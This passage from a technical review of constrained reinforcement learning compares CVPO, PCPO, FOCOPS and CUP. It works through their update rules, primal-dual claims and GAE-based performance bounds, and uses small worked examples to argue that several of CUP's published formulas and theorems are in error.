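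Liu and colleagues report that their method satisfies constraints better than their baselines and is up to 1,000 times more sample-efficient than methods that use only current data. They measure sample efficiency by the costs incurred during training as well as the number of time steps. Part of the gain probably comes from replay itself, since without any cost constraint, MPO already needed less than a tenth as many runs as PPO on the obstacle course.

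The usefulness of the exact dual depends on the constraint it enforces, and CVPO's constraint is unusual. It requires the average of $Q_C$ under the new policy to be at most $b$. $Q_C$ is the cost of taking one action and then returning to the old policy, so the constraint counts the new policy's extra cost for only one step. CPO's surrogate multiplies that extra cost by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, because the robot will follow the new policy from then on.

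Suppose the average expected cost is 10 below the limit, whether averaged over starting states or visited states. CPO's constraint then allows an average cost advantage of up to 0.1, whereas CVPO's allows up to 10. If the cost is instead 10 above the limit, CPO's constraint requires an average cost advantage of at most −0.1 and CVPO's requires at most −10, which may be impossible within the trust region. So CVPO's constraint is looser than CPO's when the cost is below the limit and stricter when it is above. Liu and colleagues claim a guarantee that the policy can recover after a bad iteration, but their formula for the ideal policy assumes that some policy in the trust region satisfies the limit.

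*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) changes the second stage instead. Its E-step computes the best ratio of new to old probability for each action, and its M-step minimises the squared error between that ratio and the network's ratio. This makes the fit a tracking problem with a fixed target, so the algorithm can plan a path to the target that stays within the cost limit, whereas AWR does not account for cost during the fit.

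The constrained weight also suits offline safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed dataset because trial and error would be too dangerous. AWR's procedure would stay the same apart from the weight, but choosing $\nu$ becomes harder. FOCOPS raises $\nu$ when new runs exceed the cost limit. Offline there are no new runs, so the algorithm has to estimate the new policy's cost with a learned function. If that function underestimates the cost, there is no new data to reveal the error before deployment.

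Offline data also makes the obstacle problem more likely, because it often mixes behavior from several people or policies. If half of the recorded robots passed on the left and half on the right, a single Gaussian fitted by weighted regression would steer between the two routes. A network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians could represent both. Weighted regression can train such a network without modification because the method requires only the log-probability of each recorded action.

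## How does CUP improve the policy first and restore the constraint second?

FOCOPS builds the cost into its target policy and then fits the network to that target, so an imperfect fit can push the network back over the cost limit. CUP first trains the network for reward alone and then corrects the cost, so its last adjustment is to the policy the robot will run. Both of CUP's stages search only among policies the network can represent, so its intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is a setting of the network's weights, unlike the nonparametric $\pi^*$ in FOCOPS.

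### PCPO, the predecessor

The order comes from PCPO, the algorithm of *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). Its first stage solves CPO's one-step problem without the cost constraint:

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)[s]\big]\le\delta.$$

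The second stage finds the closest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi_\theta}\;D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}[A_C(s,a)]\le b.$$

The distance $D$ is either the KL divergence or the ordinary ($L^2$) distance between the two sets of weights. PCPO solves both stages with CPO's Taylor approximations, which give

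$$\theta_{k+1/2}=\theta_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g,$$

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{k+1/2}-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{g_C^\top(\theta_{k+1/2}-\theta_k)+J_C(\pi_k)-b}{g_C^\top L^{-1}g_C}\Big)L^{-1}g_C.$$

As before, $g$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of the surrogate reward and surrogate cost, and $H$ is the Fisher matrix. $L$ equals $H$ for the KL projection and the identity matrix for the $L^2$ projection. The fraction is the predicted violation at $\theta_{k+1/2}$, rescaled, so the second stage does nothing if the first stage has stayed within the limit. (Yang and colleagues reprint this update with a minus sign in front of the reward step, which would lower the reward.)

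With the KL projection, PCPO's step combines $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}g_C$, as CPO's does. If the current policy is exactly at the cost limit and the reward step would exceed it, the two algorithms move in the same direction. But PCPO takes a shorter step, because its first stage goes to the edge of the trust region and the projection then removes part of that step. For the three-stride robot, actions with more reward nearly always have more cost, so the projection removes most of the step. At $\delta=0.0125$, PCPO's step is about 19% as long as CPO's and raises the reward by about 0.007 instead of 0.037.

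PCPO does better than CPO when the policy is so far over the limit that CPO needs a recovery step. PCPO's second stage has no trust region, so it has a solution whenever some policy satisfies the linearised constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* presents this as the algorithm's main improvement over earlier methods. But the solution can be far from the current policy, where the surrogates are less reliable. If the three-stride robot is 0.2 over its limit, PCPO's new policy has a KL divergence of about 0.036 from the current one, nearly three times $\delta$. Belouadah and colleagues describe the general trade-off as a simpler update in exchange for enforcing the limit only after the reward step.

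*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* found that the KL projection worked better on some tasks and the $L^2$ projection on others, and left choosing between them automatically to future work. PCPO needs $H^{-1}$ with either projection, which CUP avoids.

### CUP's first stage

CUP replaces the trust region with a penalty. Its first stage is

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A(s,a)\Big]-\alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_\theta)[s]\big]}.$$

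Here $A$ is the GAE estimate of the advantage, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The expectations also average over states drawn from a version of the state distribution that depends on $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$. The old policy comes first in the KL divergence, as in TRPO, whereas CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS put the new policy first.

The square root comes from CUP's performance bounds. For a small change in the policy, the surrogate reward grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. A plain KL penalty is therefore negligible at first, and the policy always moves a little. The square root of the KL divergence grows in proportion to the change, as the reward does, so if $\alpha$ is too large, the penalty exceeds the gain for even a tiny change and the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged. For the three-stride robot, this happens when $\alpha$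 is above about 1.73.

A small $\alpha$ has the opposite problem. At $\alpha=0.3$, the exact maximiser for the three-stride robot takes the long stride 96% of the time, far more than the current policy's one third. The square root's gradient is also undefined at $\pi_\theta=\pi_k$, where training starts, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. A program has to work around this, for example by adding a small constant under the root.

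The appendix of the NeurIPS paper drops the penalty and uses PPO's clipped objective instead, which Yang and colleagues describe as very efficient in practice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\min\Big\{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_k}A,\;\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\Big)A\Big\}\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the width of PPO's band around a ratio of 1.

The published pseudocode doesn't implement this formula. It maximises the average of $\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_k}\hat A$ minus a function of $\epsilon$ and the average advantage. The second term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it has no effect on training, and nothing would limit how far the first stage moves the policy. The function also uses $1+\epsilon$ for negative advantages, where it should use $1-\epsilon$. Someone implementing CUP should use PPO's objective as written above.

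### CUP's second stage

The second stage projects $\pi_{k+1/2}$ onto the constraint set:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi_\theta}\;D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k+1/2})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[A_C(s,a)]+\beta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_\theta)[s]\big]}\;\le\;b.$$

The first two terms form a surrogate cost. Its factor is smaller than CPO's because $A_C$ is a GAE estimate, which already adds up temporal-difference errors from several steps. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0.95$, the factor is 5.95 instead of 100. The third term is a safety margin that grows with distance from the current policy, because the surrogate becomes less accurate as the policy moves away.

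This margin can prevent any update. Suppose the three-stride robot is exactly at its limit. Any change to its policy must then lower the surrogate cost by at least $\beta$ times the square root of the divergence. When $\beta$ is above about 1.06, no change lowers the cost enough, so the current policy is the only one that satisfies the constraint. If the robot is over the limit, a $\beta$ this large can leave the second stage with no solution.

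CUP's implementation sets $\beta$ to zero. *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), the preprint that first described the method, gives two reasons. The first is that $\beta$ should be very small in large problems, because its formula has the numbers of states and actions in the denominator. In the NeurIPS version, the number of states is in the numerator, which makes $\beta$ large instead. The second reason is that the margin's gradient is proportional to that of the projection distance. This isn't true in general, because the two terms measure distance from different policies. At $\pi_{k+1/2}$, the projection distance is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, but the margin still moves the policy towards $\pi_k$. Neither argument shows that the margin is redundant, though it may be impractical.

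### One iteration of the algorithm

With these simplifications, each iteration has six steps:

1. Run $\pi_k$ for several episodes and record states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the cost return $J_C(\pi_k)$, and compute both kinds of advantage with GAE.
3. Take gradient steps on the clipped surrogate reward to get $\pi_{k+1/2}$.
4. Update the price of cost with $\nu\leftarrow\max(0,\;\nu+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-b))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
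5. Starting from the same data, take gradient steps to minimise the projection loss

$$\mathcal L_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi_\theta)[s]\big]+\nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}A_C(s,a)\Big].$$

6. Fit the two value networks to the new data.

In the experiments, each iteration collects 5,000 time steps, and a run of 500 iterations collects 2.5 million time steps. The robot never runs $\pi_{k+1/2}$, which exists only between steps 3 and 5, so that policy's cost does no harm if the second stage corrects it.

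If step 5 starts from the weights of $\pi_{k+1/2}$, the KL term has zero gradient, so the first gradient step only lowers the cost. As the policy moves away from $\pi_{k+1/2}$, the KL term pulls it back more strongly. The update formulas in the NeurIPS paper start from $\theta_k$, so the KL term pulls the policy towards $\pi_{k+1/2}$ from the beginning. Both starting points give the same policy if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, but they can give different policies after only a few gradient steps.

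### How the update of ν weakens the projection

The second stage is a true projection only if $\nu$ has the right value, which CUP does not compute. With $\beta=0$, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\nu$ is

$$J_C(\pi_k)-b+\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[A_C(s,a)].$$

Yang and colleagues drop the last term by arguing that the new policy is close to $\pi_k$, as Zhang and colleagues do for FOCOPS. The resulting rule is the same as FOCOPS's, except that FOCOPS also puts an upper bound on $\nu$.

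The argument is weaker here because CUP's second stage is meant to deal with the extra cost that the first stage may add. When the three-stride robot starts at its limit with $\nu=0$, the rule leaves $\nu$ at 0, as in FOCOPS. The projection loss then contains only the KL term, which is smallest at $\pi_{k+1/2}$, so the second stage changes nothing and the robot runs the intermediate policy, however far that policy exceeds the limit.

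CUP's second stage can also make the opposite error. Whenever $\nu$ is positive, it lowers the cost of any policy, even one already within the limit, which a true projection would leave unchanged. In practice, the second stage applies a penalty whose size depends on past violations.

CUP could check whether $\pi_{k+1/2}$ exceeds the limit by estimating the missing term from the recorded cost advantages, as Belouadah and colleagues do in CSPO. The pseudocode in the NeurIPS paper instead adds a further delay, because it computes the new value $\nu_{k+1}$ before the projection but uses the old value $\nu_k$ in the loss.

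CUP and FOCOPS update $\nu$ in the same way, but the same value of $\nu$ has different effects because it weights cost against a KL divergence in CUP and against reward in FOCOPS. In the idealised case below, CUP's $\nu$ corresponds to FOCOPS's $\nu$ divided by $\lambda$ and by the GAE factor. At $\lambda=1.5$ and a factor of 5.95, a value of 0.1 in CUP has the same effect as 0.89 in FOCOPS. A step size tuned for one algorithm may therefore work poorly for the other.

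Yang and colleagues plot $\nu$ during training in their sensitivity analysis. They report that $\nu$ stays flat when the estimated cost is under the limit, notably on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, and rises when the cost exceeds the limit. From this they conclude that the projection is important for learning a safe policy. They also suggest that a larger $\nu$ indicates a task where safety is harder to learn.

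The plots mostly show that the program follows its update rule, which raises $\nu$ after every violation. To test how much the projection matters, we would have to train without it, or with $\nu$ held at several fixed values. Comparing $\nu$ across tasks is also risky, because $\nu$ adds up violations measured in the units of the cost. If we measured a robot's speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, every violation would be 100 times as large and $\nu$ would rise 100 times as fast, though the task would be no harder.

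### Is the projection equivalent to a primal-dual problem?

Theorem 3 of the NeurIPS paper is meant to justify handling the constraint with a multiplier. It states that the projection is equivalent to

$$\max_{\nu\ge0}\;\min_{\pi_\theta}\;\Big\{D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k+1/2})+\nu\,\big(\hat C(\pi_\theta)-b\big)\Big\},$$

where $\hat C(\pi_\theta)$ is the left side of the cost constraint. The proof claims that the problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition, so that the order of optimisation doesn't matter. Three parts of this argument fail.

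The set of network policies is not convex. Averaging the action probabilities of two Gaussian policies usually gives a mixture that isn't Gaussian, so a Gaussian network can't represent it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the problem can be non-convex in the weights $\theta$, but they maintain that it is convex over the policies $\pi_\theta$. That would require the set of allowed policies to be convex, as well as the distance.

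To see what can go wrong, suppose a very limited network can represent only three policies:

| Policy | Distance from $\pi_{k+1/2}$ | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 over |
| B | 0.15 | at the limit |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 under |

The correct projection is B, the closest policy within the limit. But the inner minimisation yields A when $\nu$ is below 0.5 and C when it is above, and no value of $\nu$ yields B. The max-min value is 0.1, while the true distance to B is 0.15. An algorithm that adjusts $\nu$ step by step could alternate between A, which is unsafe, and C, which is overcautious. A real network can represent far more policies, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid such gaps.

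The safety margin is also not convex, even for unrestricted policies. Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions and takes the first 10% of the time. Raising this to 30% gives a square-root divergence of 0.341, and raising it to 20%, halfway there, gives 0.192. Since the divergence is zero at the current policy, a convex function could be at most half of 0.341 at the halfway point. This non-convexity disappears when $\beta=0$, as in the implementation, because the constraint is then linear in the action probabilities.

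Finally, the proof's claim that Slater's condition always holds relies on $\hat C(\pi_k)=0$. By the paper's definition, $\hat C(\pi_k)$ equals $J_C(\pi_k)$, so the current policy satisfies the condition only if $J_C(\pi_k)$ is below the limit. The zero may be left over from Yang and colleagues' preprint, whose appendix at one point defines the surrogate without $J_C(\pi_k)$.

The theorem does hold in a narrower case, with unrestricted policies, $\beta=0$ and at least one policy strictly within the surrogate limit. For networks, one version of the equivalence holds without convexity, provided we maximise over $\nu$ first and then minimise over policies. The maximum is infinite for every policy that breaks the constraint, so the minimisation rules those policies out. Yang and colleagues write the implemented problem in this order, but alternating gradient steps do not solve it exactly, and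 CUP's shortcut for $\nu$ moves the result further from the solution.

### When CUP and FOCOPS give the same policy

CUP improves reward first and corrects the cost second, but it can produce exactly the same policy as FOCOPS's first stage, which does both at once. This requires unrestricted policies, a plain penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$ in CUP's first stage, and a projection that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$ with $\beta=0$. Both methods must also use the same advantage estimates and surrogate cost.

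Under these conditions the first stage is Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues with $\nu=0$, so $\pi_{k+1/2}=\pi_k\exp(A/\lambda)/Z$. Substituting this into the projection distance gives, in each state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A]+\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. Minimising the distance over the constraint set is therefore the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$ over it, and the solution to that problem is $\pi^*$ at the same $\lambda$. We can also see this from the formula for the projected policy. With a multiplier $\mu$ on the cost advantage, it is

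$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_{k+1/2}\,e^{-\mu A_C}\;\propto\;\pi_k\exp\!\Big(\frac{A-\lambda\mu A_C}{\lambda}\Big),$$

which is $\pi^*$ with $\nu=\lambda\mu$.

The equivalence holds only when the two-stage update and the constrained problem use the same $\lambda$, and the same trust region can give them different values. For the three-stride robot, a first stage limited to $\delta=0.0125$ without a cost constraint has $\lambda\approx7.7$, whereas the constrained problem with the same $\delta$ has $\lambda=1.5$. This difference explains why PCPO's steps were so short.

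CUP doesn't meet the conditions even if its network can represent every policy. Its general formula writes the distance as $D(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k+1/2})$, which might suggest that the new policy comes first. But both papers then define this distance as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi_\theta)$ and use that order in their pseudocode. With this order, the exact projection is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{k+1/2}(a|s)}{c(s)+\mu A_C(s,a)},$$

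where $c(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares the two orders for the three-stride robot, with $\mu$ chosen so that the cost is exactly at the limit.

| First stage | $\pi_{k+1/2}$ | Distance in the projection | $\pi_{k+1}$ | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\lambda=1.5$ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$ | 0.309, 0.407, 0.284 | +0.037 |
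| KL penalty, $\lambda=1.5$ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi)$ | 0.344, 0.301, 0.355 | −0.016 |
| Clipping, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.400, 0.333, 0.267 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$ | 0.327, 0.352, 0.321 | +0.010 |
| Clipping, $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.400, 0.333, 0.267 | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi)$ | 0.328, 0.349, 0.323 | +0.008 |

The first row is $\pi^*$, as the derivation predicts. In the second row, the complete update lowers the reward, even though keeping the current policy would have satisfied the limit. CUP's distance heavily penalises taking probability away from actions that are likely under $\pi_{k+1/2}$, so the robot keeps more of its long strides. To offset their cost, it must take many more short strides, which earn the least reward, and fewer medium ones, which offer the best compromise between reward and cost.

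The loss comes from a large first step. With clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, the intermediate policy stays closer to $\pi_k$, and both projections raise the reward by similar amounts. A KL penalty at $\lambda=15$ has the same effect, with gains of about 0.0036 and 0.0031. CUP's order of arguments in the KL divergence is therefore reasonable if the first stage takes small steps. Because clipping is meant to keep those steps small, the mistakes in the published clipping formula are more serious than ordinary misprints.

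In the preprint, Yang and colleagues argue that FOCOPS explores less than CUP because it depends on the best policy for the current data, which may trap it in a local optimum. Given the equivalence, the order of the two stages doesn't change the result by itself, so it can't be the reason. The direction of the KL divergence might be, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi)$ discourages the network from abandoning actions that the intermediate policy still takes. The preprint has no experiment that separates these effects, and the NeurIPS paper omits the comparison.

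### One abbreviation, two names

Yang and colleagues called the algorithm Conservative Update Policy in their February 2022 preprint and credited PCPO and FOCOPS as its inspiration. In the NeurIPS paper, they kept the abbreviation but changed the name to Constrained Update Projection, which describes the second stage better. They also changed the method and its theory.

| | Preprint | NeurIPS paper |
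|---|---|---|
| First stage in the pseudocode | Square-root KL penalty | Clipped objective |
| Update of $\nu$ | Once per recorded episode | Once per iteration |
| $\nu$ in the projection loss | New value | Old value |
| Primal-dual equivalence | Assumed | Stated as Theorem 3 |
| Bounds compared with CPO's | Claimed to be tighter | Claimed to include CPO's as a special case |

The two versions of the paper describe different first stages, but CUP's rewards and costs are identical to the last digit on the five tasks that appear in both versions' tables. At least one version's pseudocode therefore doesn't match the program that produced these scores. The NeurIPS version also adds PCPO as a baseline and new tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems.

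It is also unclear whether the NeurIPS paper's tests of $\alpha$ used the square-root penalty. In the preprint, $\alpha$ is the weight on that penalty, and values from 0.1 to 0.3 gave similar results. The NeurIPS paper also reports that CUP is stable across settings of $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ no longer appears in any update in its pseudocode. If the tests did use the penalty, the stable results are not surprising. For the three-stride robot, even $\alpha=0.3$ barely limits the first-stage update, so the number and size of the gradient steps may have mattered much more than $\alpha$.

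## What do CUP's bounds for generalized advantage estimates prove?

CUP's square-root penalties and its low weight on cost advantages come from a set of performance bounds, which Yang and colleagues present as the first rigorous analysis of surrogates built from GAE. At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$ the bounds reduce to the one Achiam and colleagues had already proved for CPO. At the values of $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ used in practice, the derivations contain errors, and small examples contradict Theorem 1, Propositions 1 and 2, and Theorem 2.

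### The gap between the programs and the proofs

CPO's guarantee assumes exact advantages, but implementations of CPO and FOCOPS estimate them with GAE, which is biased when the value network $V$ is wrong.

If $V$ is exact, the bias disappears. The first one-step error in the GAE sum averages to the true advantage of the first action. Each later error averages to zero, because the current policy chooses the later actions and its advantage averages to zero over its own actions. So the average GAE estimate equals the true advantage at any $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$, and CPO's bound already applies to it. The theory had not accounted for errors in $V$.

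Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues could in principle supply one, because it allows any function $\varphi$ of the state in place of the value function. But Propositions 1 and 2, on which CUP is based, set $\varphi$ to the exact value function of the current policy, a case where none was missing.

### Jumping ahead through a run

GAE shrinks each later error by a factor $\omega=\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$, which is 0.9405 at the usual settings of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0.95$. Yang and colleagues build the same factor into the way they count states. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step under policy $\pi$. Its power $P_\pi^{t+1}$ then covers $t+1$ steps, and the mixed transition matrix is

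$$\bar P_\pi=(1-\omega)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\omega^t P_\pi^{t+1}.$$

This describes a jump of random length. The jump covers one step with probability $1-\omega$, two steps with probability $(1-\omega)\omega$, and so on, for an average of $1/(1-\omega)\approx16.8$ steps.

A jump covers more time than a step, so it needs a heavier discount. The effective discount is

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})}{1-\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}},$$

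which is about 0.832 at the usual settings. It equals $\gamma$ at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$ and zero at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=1$. The matching state distribution, $\bar d^\pi$, counts the states where the jumps land, starting from the initial distribution $\rho_0$:

$$\bar d^\pi=(1-\tilde\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\tilde\gamma^t\,\bar P_\pi^{\,t}\rho_0.$$

(One line of the appendix prints $\gamma$ for $\tilde\gamma$ in this series.)

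The distribution is simpler than its definition suggests. Summing the two series gives $\bar d^\pi=(I-\omega P_\pi)\,d^\pi/(1-\omega)$, where $d^\pi$ is the ordinary state visitation distribution. Since $\gamma P_\pi d^\pi=d^\pi-(1-\gamma)\rho_0$, we get

$$\bar d^\pi=\frac{1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}}{1-\omega}\,d^\pi+\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}(1-\gamma)}{1-\omega}\,\rho_0.$$

At the usual settings, this is a mixture of 84% ordinary visits and 16% starting states. Yang and colleagues do not give this formula, but it makes their results much easier to check.

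### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 bounds the difference in return between any two policies. Call them $\pi$ and $\pi_k$, and let $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1})-\varphi(s_t)$ be the one-step error with respect to $\varphi$. In the form that Yang and colleagues use later, the theorem is

$$\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\omega^t\big(\bar\Delta_t-\epsilon_t\big)\;\le\;J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\omega^t\big(\bar\Delta_t+\epsilon_t\big),$$

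$$\bar\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar d^{\pi_k}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t|s_t)}-1\Big)\delta_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],\qquad \epsilon_t=\big\|\bar d^{\pi}-\bar d^{\pi_k}\big\|_1\,\max_s\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta_t\,|\,s_0=s]\big|.$$

The proof has three steps. The first rewrites the return as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[\varphi(s_0)]+\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar d^\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\omega^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta_t\,|\,s_0=s]\Big].$$

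This is correct, and is Kakade and Langford's telescoping argument with the steps of a run grouped into jumps. The second step subtracts the same expression for $\pi_k$ and replaces $\bar d^\pi$ with $\bar d^{\pi_k}$. The error from that replacement is at most $\epsilon_t$ by Hölder's inequality, and this bound is also correct.

The third step contains an error. It has to express $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta_t\,|\,s_0=s]$, an average over runs of the new policy, in terms of runs of the old one. Yang and colleagues multiply $\delta_t$ by the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$. This corrects for the choice of action at that step, but not for the chance of reaching the state $s_t$, which depends on every earlier action. A full correction would multiply $\delta_t$ by the ratios for all steps from $0$ to $t$, so theirs is right only for the $t=0$ term.

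The theorem allows $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=1$, where $\bar d^\pi$ is the starting distribution for every policy. Every $\epsilon_t$ is then zero, so the two sides of the bound are equal. If $\varphi$ is the current policy's value function, both sides equal CPO's surrogate. The theorem would therefore make that surrogate exact for any two policies, however different, with no error from using the old policy's states.

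The theorem also fails at the usual settings. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability 10% and, once there, steps onto a staircase with probability 10%, at a cost of 1. Otherwise the run ends at no cost. A new policy raises both probabilities to 20%. At $\gamma=0.99$, the cost return rises from 0.0099 to 0.0396, an increase of 0.0297. At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0.95$, Theorem 1's upper bound on this increase is 0.0210. CPO's surrogate predicts an increase of 0.0198 because it uses the old policy's probability of entering the corridor, and $\epsilon_t$ adds far too little to make up the difference.

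### One ratio for a whole sum of errors

Propositions 1 and 2 turn Theorem 1 into surrogates that a program can compute. Proposition 1 is a lower bound on the change in return, and Proposition 2 is the matching upper bound for cost:

$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_k)\le\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\bar d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[A_C^{\mathrm{GAE}}(s,a)+\frac{2\tilde\gamma\,(\omega(|S|-1)+1)\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\omega)}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\Big].$$

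Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average absolute one-step error. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Proposition 3 uses Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities to replace the average distance with $\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)]}$. This substitution is valid, and it introduces the square roots in CUP's objectives.

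The surrogate in Proposition 2 does not follow from Theorem 1. The theorem multiplies each later error by a separate ratio, as if the new policy chose every action, but the surrogate multiplies the whole GAE sum by the first action's ratio alone. The later errors then come from the old policy's actions and average to zero.

CUP's low weight on the cost advantage, $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)=5.95$ against CPO's 100, is therefore hard to justify, because the average GAE estimate is no larger than the ordinary cost advantage. With the mixture formula for $\bar d^{\pi_k}$, the surrogate's predicted change in cost becomes

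$$(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}[A_C]\;+\;\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a\sim\pi}[A_C].$$

The first term contains CPO's prediction, and the second contains the extra cost of following the new policy for just the first step and then going back to the old one. At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0.95$, CPO's prediction gets 5% of the weight. For the robot near the staircase, CUP's surrogate predicts an increase of 0.0104, about a third of the true increase.

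The penalty in Proposition 2 does not reliably cover the shortfall. For example, suppose a robot is always in the same state and has one dangerous action, which costs 1. The old policy takes it 1% of the time and the new one 2%, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the cost return rises from 1 to 2. Theorem 1 gives exactly this increase, because its third step is valid when there is only one state. In Proposition 2, the surrogate contributes 0.06 and the penalty 0.29, which would limit the increase to 0.35. The same example with a reward of −1 contradicts Proposition 1.

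Part of the problem is that Propositions 1 and 2 contain the penalty for only one step. Theorem 1 adds up the terms $\omega^t\epsilon_t$ over all later steps, which can multiply the penalty by $1/(1-\omega)\approx16.8$. Restoring this factor would make the bound hold in the example above, but not in general. It can still fail for rare, costly actions, which a safety bound should cover. If the probability of the dangerous action goes from 0.01% to 0.02%, the cost return rises by 0.01, but the bound with the restored factor allows a rise of only 0.0011.

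CUP's program avoids most of the consequences. It sets the safety margin $\beta$ to zero and updates $\nu$ without using the surrogate, so the factor 5.95 only changes the scale of $\nu$. A program that enforced CUP's constraint as written, with averages over the recorded states, would be much too permissive. If the cost return were 10 below the limit and there were no margin, it would allow an average cost advantage of 1.68, compared with 0.1 for CPO.

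### What happens at $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$

At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}=0$ both errors vanish. Only the term with $t=0$ survives in Theorem 1, so the ratio has no earlier actions to correct for, and the GAE sum has only one error. We also have $\omega=0$, $\tilde\gamma=\gamma$ and $\bar d^{\pi_k}=d^{\pi_k}$. Proposition 1 becomes

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[A(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_V}{1-\gamma}D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_k,\pi)[s]\Big],$$

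where $\epsilon_V$ is the counterpart of $\epsilon_C$ for reward. Yang and colleagues describe this, in their Remark 1, as a unification with CPO's bound. The formula has the same shape, but their error term is larger than CPO's. CPO takes the absolute value of the average advantage, so gains and losses cancel, whereas Yang and colleagues average the absolute values. In the example with the dangerous action at 1% and 2%, the two error terms are 0.01 and about 0.03.

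### Why the number of states appears

Even if the propositions were true, they would rarely improve on CPO's bound. Multiplying out the constants gives a total penalty coefficient of

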